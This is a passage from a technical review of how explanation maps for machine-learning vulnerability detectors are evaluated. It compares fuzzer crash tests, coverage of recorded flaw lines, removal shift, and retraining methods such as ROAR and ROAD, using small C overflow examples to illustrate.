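The team points out that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, the two methods designed for graphs, have the best value in four of the six combinations of program and detector. Two of those four leads are very small (2.15 against 2.14, and 0.73 against 0.71). On Libxml2, only GNNExplainer with Devign and PGExplainer with ReVeal did clearly better than random lines. On Giflib, all the maps did better than random lines, but AFL with no targets did about as well as most of them.

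Random lines also beat both conventional tools on Libming and Libxml2. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from sending the fuzzer to the right function, and less from choosing lines within it.

The team also measured how long the fuzzer took to reproduce crashes from seven known flaws, using targets from SmoothGrad on Devign. For six of them, the targets made the fuzzer about two to five times as fast. The time for one flaw in Libxml2 fell from 13 minutes 12 seconds to 2 minutes 41 seconds. The seventh flaw took three and a half hours, while AFL hadn't found it after a day. These savings are useful, but the team didn't test random lines in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the marked lines were better targets than other lines in the same functions.

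### Comparing the crashes with descriptive accuracy

Ganz and colleagues then measured descriptive accuracy on the same programs, again as a drop in performance. On Devign, most values were close to zero and differed little between methods. On ReVeal, GradCAM and SmoothGrad scored best. Yet across both detectors, GradCAM had the smallest share of executed lines of the four methods, and GNNExplainer, which had lower descriptive accuracy, had the largest. The team concluded that the lines GradCAM and SmoothGrad marked were unrelated to the underlying vulnerability.

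That conclusion is too strong. SmoothGrad had the shortest crash distance of any method in the table and the second-largest share of executed lines. The crash distance is an average over both detectors, so it isn't conclusive on its own. The team reports that, with ReVeal alone, GNNExplainer did best on both measures. But they also report that every method beat random lines on both, which would be surprising if SmoothGrad's lines were unrelated to the crashes.

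Crashes per path agree with descriptive accuracy to some extent. On ReVeal, the only detector for which descriptive accuracy distinguished the methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM take the first two places on Libming, GradCAM comes first on Giflib, and PGExplainer comes first only on Libxml2. Ganz and colleagues regard crashes per path as the counterpart of descriptive accuracy, so one would most expect to see the disagreement in this comparison.

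One clear counterexample is SmoothGrad on Libming, which had a low descriptive accuracy but the fastest rise in crashes per path. This shows that a useful map can score badly, not that a useless map can score well. The argument that GradCAM's maps scored well but found little rests mainly on GradCAM's low share of executed lines.

### Explanations built into the detector

The built-in explanations of LineVul and VulDeeLocator had an advantage of up to 400% in descriptive accuracy, but they were only average at leading to crashes. GNNExplainer and SmoothGrad both beat them on lines executed, and SmoothGrad also beat them on distance.

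The 400% increase may be small in absolute terms, because most of the separate methods scored close to zero. A rise from 0.05 to 0.25, for example, would be an increase of 400%.

Ganz and colleagues attribute the high scores to joint training. They say the developers train the explanation on the lines that patches modify. If many patches change length calculations, the detector may learn to flag length calculations, and the explanation may learn to mark them. Deleting those lines would then change the prediction, even if the function's flaw is elsewhere.

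This could happen, but it may not describe LineVul. Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues report in *LocVul* (2026) that LineVul's developers trained it only to classify whole functions. It ranks lines afterwards by adding up the trained model's attention to the tokens in each line. Kalouptsoglou's team consulted LineVul's published code to build their own version, so they had good reason to get this right. *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) also calls LineVul's approach unsupervised, meaning here that its developers did not train it on labelled lines.

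If they are right, nobody trained LineVul's explanation on patched lines, so joint training can't be the reason for its high descriptive accuracy. LineVul could still have learned artifacts, since its labels also come from patches, and its attention might reflect those artifacts. A fairer test would compare one detector's built-in map with separate maps of the same predictions.

### Objections to the crash measures

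Crashes are independent of the detector, but they are worse for distinguishing an artifact from a flaw. In `read_name`, the null test in line 3 runs just before the crash, so a map that marks it gets a hit and a short distance. So would a map that marks a harmless logging macro in the line above an unchecked copy. If the artifacts a detector has learned are usually close to flaws, maps that mark them will do well on both measures.

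These measures can also undervalue the origin of a flaw, such as the overflowing counter in Libxml2, because it can be further from the crash than irrelevant lines are.

Each method also sends the fuzzer to different lines, so the methods produce different crashes and are hard to compare. Suppose one map points to the right lines for a flaw that needs a very specific input, and another points to the wrong lines, which are near a different bug that almost any input triggers. After an hour, the fuzzer may have found no crashes with the first map and many with the second. The second map would look better, although it missed the flaw that the detector flagged. The team could have avoided this by scoring every method on the same set of known crashes. Their test with seven known flaws came close to this, but it included only one combination of detector and method.

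Ganz and colleagues accept that a crash near a marked line might come from an unrelated defect. They argue that a defect so close to a suspected vulnerability deserves investigation anyway, which is a fair defence of the method as a way to find bugs. They also argue that such cases should be rare because current detectors perform well. This is close to circular, because it relies on the detectors having found real flaws, and feature overfitting is a reason to doubt that they did.

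Many flaws never cause a crash. If a program doesn't check whether a user is allowed to delete a file, it will delete the file and carry on normally. The team replies that fuzzers and learned detectors can find mostly the same kinds of flaws. Of the 38 types they list that learned detectors can find, fuzzers can find 26. The other 12 include command injection and missing authorisation, so the experiment provides little evidence about maps of such flaws.

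They also say that the method doesn't need to confirm every flaw, since a sample is enough to choose between explanation methods. This works only if the flaws that cause crashes are representative of those the analyst cares about. For small programs or short time limits, where the fuzzer finds few crashes, they recommend inspecting examples by hand instead of returning to descriptive accuracy.

The experiment also does not show why the two kinds of score differ. The team infers feature overfitting from the gap, but never trained one detector with an artifact and another without it to see whether the gap changed. The gap could also come from an unfaithful map or a flaw the fuzzer couldn't reach.

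### Checking maps against recorded flaws

Cheng and colleagues avoided the fuzzer by using datasets that record where the flaws are. They tested ten explanation methods, five for graphs and five for token sequences, on seven detectors. They counted DeepLift in both groups because it has a version for each. DeepLift compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input and passes the difference backwards through the layers.

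They took test programs from BigVul, which contains real code, and SARD, a collection of test cases with labelled flaws. They scored only functions that the detector had correctly flagged. They used fidelity as a stand-in for descriptive accuracy. Fidelity is the average drop in the predicted probability of a flaw after masking the top $k$ tokens or nodes. This is the drop convention, so higher is better.

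For the match with the flaw, they used a coverage rate:

$$\mathrm{LC} = \frac{|s^e \cap s^v|}{|s^v|}$$

$s^e$ is the set of tokens or nodes the method ranks highest, and $s^v$ is the set in the recorded lines. If the recorded lines contain eight tokens and the top seven include two of them, the coverage is 2/8, or 25%. Coverage is calculated separately for triggering lines, where the flaw takes effect, and fixing lines, which the patch changes. One SARD program fills a 50-byte buffer and then copies 99 bytes out of it. The copy is the triggering line. The official repair enlarges the buffer to 100 bytes, so the fixing lines are the ones that create and fill it.

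The table gives results for SySeVR, a detector that reads tokens, using the top seven tokens. Coverage refers to fixing lines, and the last row shows the best coverage possible with seven tokens.

| Method | Fidelity, SARD | Coverage, SARD | Fidelity, BigVul | Coverage, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
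| Gradient × input | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random tokens | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Best possible | – | 0.86 | – | 0.28 |

On SARD, LIME has twice the fidelity of DeepLift but slightly lower coverage. The two scores don't always rank methods differently, and on VulDeePecker DeepLift came last on both. But choosing a method for SySeVR by fidelity would have missed the one that marks most of the fix.

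In the BigVul columns, masking LIME's seven tokens lowered SySeVR's score by 0.22, compared with 0.01 for random tokens, so LIME had found tokens that affected the detector's output. But these tokens covered no more of the fix than random ones did. This shows more clearly than anything in the crash experiment that a map can do well on a deletion test and still miss the recorded flaw.

This demonstration is imperfect because the records contain mistakes. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work that found that 20% to 71% of the vulnerabilities in real-world datasets were mislabeled. Wrong labels would lower the coverage of even a good method.

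Graph detectors gave similar results. GNNExplainer's fidelity on the detector IVDetect stayed between 74% and 92% on SARD, while its coverage of triggering lines ranged from 7% to 64%. All five graph methods covered fewer of the fixing lines than random nodes did when explaining ReVeal or Devign on BigVul.

However, the two studies differ on which method is best. On SARD, GradCAM had the best coverage of triggering lines, and GNNExplainer was usually worse than random. Of the methods tested in the crash experiment, GNNExplainer had the largest share of executed lines and GradCAM the smallest. The studies used different programs, detector training and definitions of success, so each ranking may be right for its own conditions, but neither study justifies recommending one method for vulnerability detectors in general.

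Coverage is also a strict measure. Pintore and colleagues show a function from BigVul in which the flaw is in line 4, but CodeBERT's prediction relied on lines 3 and 5. The overlap is zero, though an analyst who looked at those lines would almost certainly see line 4. A distance measure would give this map a better score. Even so, the low overlap that Pintore and colleagues found in 2025 suggests that the problem extends to detectors built on language models, which Cheng and colleagues did not include.

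### Bad maps or bad detectors

Cheng and colleagues blame the poor coverage on explanation methods that are bad at selecting the features that matter and on detectors that have learned artifacts. They ran three more tests to check whether the detectors had learned artifacts.

In the first, they masked one to three random tokens or nodes at a time, 100 times per function, and looked at the cases where this switched the prediction from vulnerable to clean. In 43% to 90% of these cases, depending on the detector, the masking didn't touch the triggering or fixing lines. They took this as evidence that detectors respond to irrelevant code.

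The figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If a tenth of a function's tokens belong to the recorded lines, 90% of random single-token changes will miss those lines, as will about 73% of random three-token changes. A detector that responded equally to every token would produce figures in the same range. The test shows that detectors respond to code outside the recorded lines, but not that they respond to it more than to the recorded lines.

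The second test is more informative because it changes what the detector can learn. The team selected pairs from SARD in which the flawed and repaired functions had the same number of lines, so the two versions differed mainly in the lines that fix the flaw. A detector trained on such pairs has fewer artifacts to rely on. The table compares maps of the original ReVeal and the retrained one for two broad types of flaw, using the top seven nodes.

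| Method | Fidelity, original | Fidelity, retrained | Coverage of fix, original | Coverage of fix, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| DeepLift | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| PGExplainer | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

For the first three methods, the maps covered more of the fix while their fidelity fell, as one would expect if some of the original fidelity had come from artifacts. (GNN-LRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that scores paths through the graph.) The effect was weaker on IVDetect, where DeepLift's coverage of the fix fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

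When Cheng and colleagues masked the fixing lines, the original ReVeal detector's score fell by 0.179 and the retrained detector's by 0.154. By this measure, retraining had not made ReVeal depend more on the fix. They conclude that masking is an unreliable way to measure importance. But the result could equally mean that the retrained detector does not rely more on those lines, and that the maps moved for some other reason.

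The third test checked whether detectors that respond to the usual fix also respond to other ways of removing the flaw. It used 100 correctly flagged functions of each type, repaired in ways that did not occur in the training data. For the program with the 50-byte buffer, such a repair could shrink the destination or copy fewer bytes instead of enlarging the buffer. The detectors classified only between 10% and 32% of these repaired functions as clean. Their accuracy was 55 to 87 percentage points higher on functions with the usual repair.

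A map can cover the fixing lines perfectly even if the detector has learned only what repairs usually look like in its dataset. Such a detector would flag a program just for having the number 50 where repaired programs have 100. Coverage of known lines, like descriptive accuracy, can overstate how much a detector has learned about flaws.

At least one of the new repairs seems to be faulty, though. In the published example, the version with the smaller destination buffer cuts its size from 100 bytes to 50 but keeps a later line that writes to the hundredth byte. As printed, that program still overflows the buffer, so a detector would be right to flag it. One example can't explain a difference of 55 points or more, but the team wrote these repairs by hand, so others could be faulty too. Running the repaired programs with a sanitizer would have caught such mistakes.

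### Training a model to output the flawed lines

If explanations of a detector are bad at finding flaws, one alternative is to train a second model to find them. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues first use a detector based on CodeBERT to classify functions as vulnerable or not. They pass the functions classified as vulnerable to CodeT5, a language model they trained on pairs of functions and flawed lines from BigVul. CodeT5 then outputs the lines it predicts are vulnerable.

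CodeT5 sometimes writes a line that isn't in the function, such as a call to `copyString` where the code has `strcpy`. Each invented line is replaced with the most similar real one, and the result is compared with LineVul's attention ranking. The results are averaged over ten repetitions.

| Measure | Lines from CodeT5 | Attention ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flawed line in the top ten | 82.8% | 71.4% |
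| Share of flawed lines in the top ten | 79.0% | 57.7% |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the first flawed line | 0.794 | 0.436 |
| Flawed lines found by reading 1% of all lines | 29.8% | 28.6% |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the first flawed line is at the top of the list, 0.5 if it is second, and so on. The first three rows show a clear improvement. The last row is almost a tie, so an analyst with time to read only 1% of a large codebase would gain little.

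Kalouptsoglou and colleagues use a separate model to choose the lines, and say this keeps their approach from passing on irrelevant patterns the detector has learned. But that model learned from the same dataset and can pick up artifacts of its own, such as which kinds of lines BigVul patches usually change. They tested the approach only on BigVul, using a split on which their detector had an F1 score of 0.91. Detectors with similar scores on BigVul have relied heavily on code layout, so this result needs confirmation on other projects.

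Le and Huynh (2026), in *X-LocVul*, found more problems in a similar pipeline. After they normalized formatting, 91% of the lines CodeT5 wrote still matched no line in the function. When they replaced each with the most similar real line, the top choice was correct in 84% of cases. The 91% figure is hard to reconcile with the results of Kalouptsoglou's team, whose model reproduced the exact set of flawed lines for about 60% of functions. Le and Huynh did not keep the individual outputs, so nobody can check what caused the difference.

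They also tested their detector on code from a later period, using the alarm threshold that had worked best on earlier data. The detector still ranked flawed functions above clean ones more often than chance, but none of the flawed functions reached the threshold, so the pipeline would never have used CodeT5 to pick out a line.

Even if this approach worked perfectly, it would help only the analyst. CodeT5 is a separate model from the detector, so its lines can't show a developer why the detector raised the alarm.

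## Could the act of removal be producing the score?

A vulnerability detector is trained on complete functions. When a researcher blanks out the top-ranked tokens of `read_name` to calculate descriptive accuracy, the detector receives an input unlike anything in its training data, and its output may fall for that reason alone. This change in the kind of input, caused by deleting or blanking parts of it, is called removal shift. Like feature overfitting, removal shift can give a high score to a map that marks irrelevant code. But a detector with feature overfitting relied on that code, whereas with removal shift the code may have had no effect on the output until someone removed it.

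### One line, removed in three ways

Imagine a detector that has learned to recognise the flaw in `read_name`, gives the function a score of 0.94, and ignores the null test in line 3. A bad map ranks line 3 first, so the test removes it. Deleting the line leaves this:

```c
1  int read_name(const char *packet, size_t len) {
2      char name[64];
4          return -1;
5      memcpy(name, packet, len);
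6      return save_name(name, len);
7  }
```

The `return -1` in line 4 no longer depends on a condition, so the function always returns before it reaches the copy. The overflow can't happen any more, so a good detector should classify the function as clean.

One could instead keep the line's position and replace its six tokens, `if ( packet == NULL )`, with zero vectors. One could also replace the line with neutral code, such as `if (shutting_down)`, where `shutting_down` is an unrelated global flag. The function still overflows whenever the flag is off. The scores in the table are invented but plausible.

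| Line 3 becomes | What the detector receives | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid code without the flaw | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Six zero vectors | Something that is not C code | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| `if (shutting_down)` | Valid code with the flaw | 0.94 | 0 |

The map is equally wrong in all three rows, but only the last drop reflects that. The first drop is large because the deletion happened to repair the function. The second could have been almost any size, since the detector never learned to handle zero vectors in the middle of a function.

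Replacing the removed code with neutral code is the best choice here, but someone who understands the function has to write it. For example, `if (len == 0)` looks harmless, but a detector might treat it as the missing length check. Most published scores come from methods that take less work. Warnecke and colleagues used zero vectors for VulDeePecker, and Ganz and colleagues deleted nodes or lines.

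### How much of a drop can come from removal alone?

The best-known measurement comes from image recognition. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used a network that classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

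Comparing a map with a random ranking corrects for some of this, because random removal also produces strange inputs. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that masking random tokens hardly changed SySeVR's score on BigVul, so masking itself had little effect on that detector.

However, a random baseline corrects only for the average disturbance. Many of the tokens marked in VulDeePecker's maps were brackets and semicolons. Blanking six brackets probably damages a statement's structure more than blanking six variable names does, so a map that marks brackets could beat a random ranking for that reason. *GInX-Eval* (2023), a method for testing explanations of graph networks, describes a related bias in which replacing features with a fixed value favours those far from that value, because they change the most.

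When a researcher replaces some tokens and a model's output changes, the replacement is plainly the cause for that particular model, so one could object that there is nothing to correct. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that the replacement is the cause but give a different reason for concern. Suppose one trains a language model to rate single words as positive or negative, and then explains its ratings by replacing the word with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. Every explanation compares a word's score with the model's score for the mask token alone. The training data never included that token, so its score depends largely on the model's random starting weights and on design choices. Two models could therefore learn the same things about words and still give the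 same map different scores.

Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned from data. A score that depends on random starting weights partly reflects those weights instead.

### Different removal tests disagree

If the replacement affects the score, changing the replacement should change which explanation method looks best. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using a network trained on CIFAR-10 images. They compared four explanation methods, including SHAP and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. As a control, they added an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using the network.

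When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient × input did best with the mean colour as the replacement, and SHAP did best with random colours. A second test removed the least relevant pixels first, in which case a good map should lower the network's score as little as possible. In that test, the edge detector was among the best two methods and gradient × input was the worst. The edge detector ignores the network, so its map can't be faithful to it, and its high ranking came from something other than faithfulness.

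Tomsett and colleagues offer a partial explanation. An edge detector gives low relevance to areas of uniform colour, and painting those over with the mean colour removes little that helps identify the object. Painting over an outline the same way often leaves it visible, so that doesn't remove much either.

They also checked whether the scores agreed from image to image. The table gives the range of correlations across the four methods and the edge detector. "One at a time" means altering single pixels and checking whether the changes in output match the relevance values. A lower score is better in tests that remove the least relevant pixels first, so if these tests agreed with the others, the correlation would be negative.

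| Scores compared | Correlation | Sign if they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first: mean colour and random colours | 0.57 to 0.77 | Positive |
| Most relevant first and one at a time | 0.00 to 0.34 | Positive |
| Least relevant first and one at a time | −0.22 to −0.09 | Negative |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.11 to 0.77 | Negative |

The value in the last row has the wrong sign. On images where removing the most relevant pixels lowered the network's score a lot, removing the least relevant ones tended to do so too. This is probably because some predictions are fragile and their scores fall whichever pixels are removed, as removal shift would cause.

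The methods' ranking also varied from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in this experiment was 0.48. An analyst investigating one alarm therefore can't assume that the method with the best average score also produces the best map for that alarm.

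Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and they present the result as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. Even if the scores had agreed, they could still have measured the wrong thing. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of these checks, explains that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

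### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in which the model gets used to the gaps before anyone measures its accuracy:

1. Train a model and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
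4. Repeat this for larger shares of pixels and for other explanation methods.

The faster the accuracy of the new models falls, the better the explanation method. On three collections of photographs, gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third common method did no better than a random ranking, although all three had seemed to work without retraining. Two other methods did far better than random. Both combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

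Integrated Gradients had the best average descriptive accuracy in Warnecke and colleagues' security experiments. The result on photographs shows that a good score measured without retraining can disappear when the model is retrained, though it doesn't overturn that ranking.

The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Outsiders can't run the test on a commercial language model because they can't retrain the model.

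A more basic problem is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose a detector relies on the `LOG_EVENT` macro, and the programmers of the logging project also begin their function names with `lg_`, which the detector ignores. A map that marks the macro is correct. ROAR deletes the macro from every function and trains a new detector. The new detector learns the prefix instead and is just as accurate, so the correct map gets the worst possible score.

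Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if accuracy doesn't fall, either the removed features were uninformative or the same information was available elsewhere. Madsen and others later reduced the problem by computing fresh maps from each new model before removing more features. In the example, the second round of maps would mark the prefix, and the next removal would delete it. But those maps describe the retrained detector, which nobody uses. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR to test another explanation method, says the test is more an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

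The difference also affects an example that Hooker and colleagues use to argue for retraining. They generated artificial data with 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label $y$ depends only on $z$, and $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features contain information about the label. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16. The researchers ranked the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible map would. Removing these features quickly reduced the accuracy of a linear model that was not retrained, but with retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

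But the original model probably did use the 12 features. Suppose there are only two features, $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$. The second feature alone contains no information about $z$, yet a model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly, and removing $x_2$ ruins its predictions. A map that gives $x_2$ high relevance is right about this model. In the larger example, a retrained model can do without the 12 features because the four informative ones contain the noise in different proportions, so the model can combine them to cancel it. Retraining therefore tests whether a model could predict the label without certain features, not whether the original model used them, which is what a faithful map has to show.

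Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a small example of both kinds of removal in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*. They had a large language model describe each function from seven angles, such as its memory accesses and data flow, and trained a detector on the code together with the descriptions. They then tested it without the descriptions and, for comparison, trained a separate detector on code alone.

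| Detector | F1 score | Accuracy | Share of flawed functions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and descriptions | 77.2% | 75.5% | 82.3% |
| Descriptions withheld in testing | 67.1% | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| Trained on code alone | 69.9% | 67.9% | 73.7% |

Withholding the descriptions lowered the detector's F1 score by 10.1 percentage points. Trad and colleagues treat this drop only as a test of how much the detector relies on the descriptions, because it had never worked without them and removing them shifted its input distribution. They estimate that the descriptions add 7.3 points by comparing it with the detector trained on code alone.

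The order is reversed for accuracy. Withholding the descriptions lowers accuracy by 4.2 points, and training without them lowers it by 7.6. The detector raised far fewer alarms when the descriptions were missing, which hurt its F1 score more than its accuracy. So removal shift doesn't always exaggerate the importance of what was removed, and its direction can depend on the performance measure.

### Hiding where the gaps are

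Retraining has another flaw, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If the gaps left by removed pixels are visible, the retrained model can learn from their positions. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the pattern of removed pixels, and for one explanation method it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given complete images.

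The same could happen with code. Suppose a method marks the `memcpy` in the middle of flawed functions and the final `return` in clean ones. A detector retrained with those tokens blanked could tell flawed functions from clean ones by where the blanks are. Its accuracy would stay high, so the map would seem to have missed the important tokens.

Rong and colleagues express the leak in terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let $C$ be the true class, $M$ the pattern of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image:

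$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the pattern of gaps, and the third is the information the pattern would add if the altered image were already known. If the gaps are obvious, the altered image already shows the pattern, so the third term is zero and the second term counts in full. If the gaps are well hidden, the last two terms nearly cancel.

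Their repair, called ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the gaps and skips the retraining:

1. Remove the top-ranked share of pixels.
2. For each removed pixel, write an equation that sets it to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one.
3. Solve the equations together, since some neighbours are missing too.
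4. Add a little random noise and run the original model on the result.

Removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods when the removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour and the model was not retrained. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01. It was 0.58 when the gaps left by the removed pixels were hidden. Hiding the gaps also made retraining matter much less. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 for the fixed colour. Evaluating one method with hidden gaps and no retraining took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

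These are large improvements for images, but the repair depends on neighbouring pixels having similar colours. Code has no equivalent, because tokens such as `len` and a closing bracket can't be meaningfully averaged. A language model could fill the gaps with plausible tokens, but it might well restore the very token that was removed, such as `memcpy`.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished maps without using the model or the data, so the changes could not have added any information about the model. The changes often improved the ROAR score anyway, which the paper attributes to a bias towards blurry maps. It also found the same association between blurriness and performance with ROAD. This bias may partly explain why the two winning methods in the ROAR experiments did well, since they tended to remove whole objects instead of scattered pixels.

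### Training the model to expect gaps

How words are replaced can greatly affect a text model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways: deleting them, replacing them with a mask token, replacing them with zero vectors, hiding them from the model's attention, and averaging predictions over words that a language model suggested. The mask token and the attention method disturbed the models least. On short texts labelled by sentiment, zero vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens. Since the removed words were the same, the difference must have come from the replacement. This suggests that the scores for VulDeePecker, which relied on zero vectors, may contain some removal shift, though VulDeePecker is a different kind of network.

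Hase and colleagues then added a copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered the models' accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points, but raised their accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

The new training also changed the explanations' scores. The table gives comprehensiveness, the drop after deleting the marked words, in percentage points (higher is better).

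| Dataset | LIME, ordinary training | LIME, with gaps | Integrated Gradients, ordinary training | Integrated Gradients, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 15.5 | 11.8 |

LIME's scores fell by 7 to 16 points. Hase and colleagues explain that a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme with inputs it has never seen, so ordinary models make explanations look better than they are. But the new training could also have taught the models to rely on more words at once, since any word might be missing. Removing a few words would then matter less, and scores would fall even without any removal shift.

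Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this approach further:

1. While fine-tuning the model, leave half of each batch intact. In every text of the other half, mask a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all of them.
2. Mask the tokens that a map ranks highest, and check whether the model's internal activations still look like those for randomly masked texts.
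3. Measure performance, recompute the map on the masked text, mask the next tokens, and continue until none are left.

A map counts as faithful only if masking the tokens it marks as important lowers performance more than masking random tokens does. In tests on 16 datasets, explanation methods that work by masking tokens were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. The second step checks whether the masked inputs are familiar to the model, which earlier tests had assumed. This check can detect unfamiliar inputs, but an input that passes may still be unfamiliar.

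Training a model with masks avoids ROAR's problem of judging one model by another, as long as the developers deploy that same model. It doesn't help evaluate a detector that someone else has already trained without masks.

Training with random masking may also suit vulnerability detectors poorly. Both teams worked with ordinary text, which often contains several words that point to the same answer. In `read_name`, the flaw depends on a few tokens. If random masking removes `memcpy` but the label remains "vulnerable", the detector can fit that label only from what is left, such as the null test or the names. This could make feature overfitting worse. Masking only code unrelated to the flaw would be safer, but that requires knowing where the flaw is.

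### Removing a random part of a graph

Code graphs are even easier to break. Deleting the `memcpy` node in `read_name` leaves three arguments that belong to no call, a structure that no parser would produce from valid code.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. Fidelity is usually scored by removing the whole marked part of a graph at once, or by keeping only that part. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the accepted explanation for why a molecule causes mutations is a nitro group with two edges. A network's training data contains whole molecules and no graphs that small, so its output for the nitro group alone means little.

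Zheng and colleagues also rule out retraining the network, since the evaluator often can't do it. They instead remove a random portion of the marked edges, so that each altered graph stays closer to a normal one, then repeat this many times and average the results. *F-Fidelity* (2024) extends the approach beyond graphs.

Removing less keeps the input realistic but makes it harder to notice features that can stand in for each other. The detector's score, for example, stays at 0.95 until both unchecked copies are gone, and then falls to 0.05. Suppose a map marks ten parts of the function, including both copies. Removing all ten lowers the score by 0.90. Removing two of the ten at random takes out both copies in only one of the 45 possible pairs, so the average drop is 0.02.

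Zheng and colleagues report that their scores agree better than the usual ones with gold-standard measures, which compare a map with a known explanation such as the nitro group. This is good evidence for their scores if the network learned to recognise nitro groups. If it learned an artifact instead, a faithful map would mark the artifact, and agreement with the gold-standard measures would count against the scores.

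### A repaired test still rewards the artifact

Removal shift explains almost none of the score drop for the detector that learned the logging macro. Deleting `LOG_EVENT` leaves an ordinary function without a log message, like many in the training data. Replacing the macro with another harmless call, or hiding the gap in any other way, would give the same large drop. Masked training might change how much weight the detector gives to the macro, but as long as the macro predicts the label, using it still reduces the training loss.

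The map's score under ROAR would depend on what else a new detector could learn. If unchecked copies were too hard to recognise, accuracy would fall sharply without the macro, and the map that marks the macro would score very well. If the new detector learned to recognise them, accuracy would stay high, and the same map would score badly even though it described the original detector correctly.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge in their account of masked training that a good explanation reflects what the model has learned, even though what it learned may be a bad basis for decisions. A better removal method can show that the 0.83 drop came from the detector's reliance on `LOG_EVENT` and not from a strange input, but an analyst who follows the map will still end up at a harmless log message.

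## How can a bad explanation be told from a bad model?

If a map ranks the null test in line 3 of `read_name` first, the map alone can't show whether the detector relied on that test or the explanation method was wrong. To find out, one can test directly whether the detector relies on that code. One can also build a detector that has to rely on a chosen feature and check whether its maps mark that feature.

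### Maps that do worse than random ones

In 2021, Ganz and colleagues applied twelve explanation methods to three graph detectors and added random maps as a baseline. The table shows the descriptive accuracy of eight of the methods on two of the detectors. The Devign column gives the drop in F1 score and the ReVeal column gives the drop in accuracy, so values can be compared only within a column. Higher values are better.

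| Method | Devign | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| GradCAM | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Gradients | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| PGExplainer | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 |
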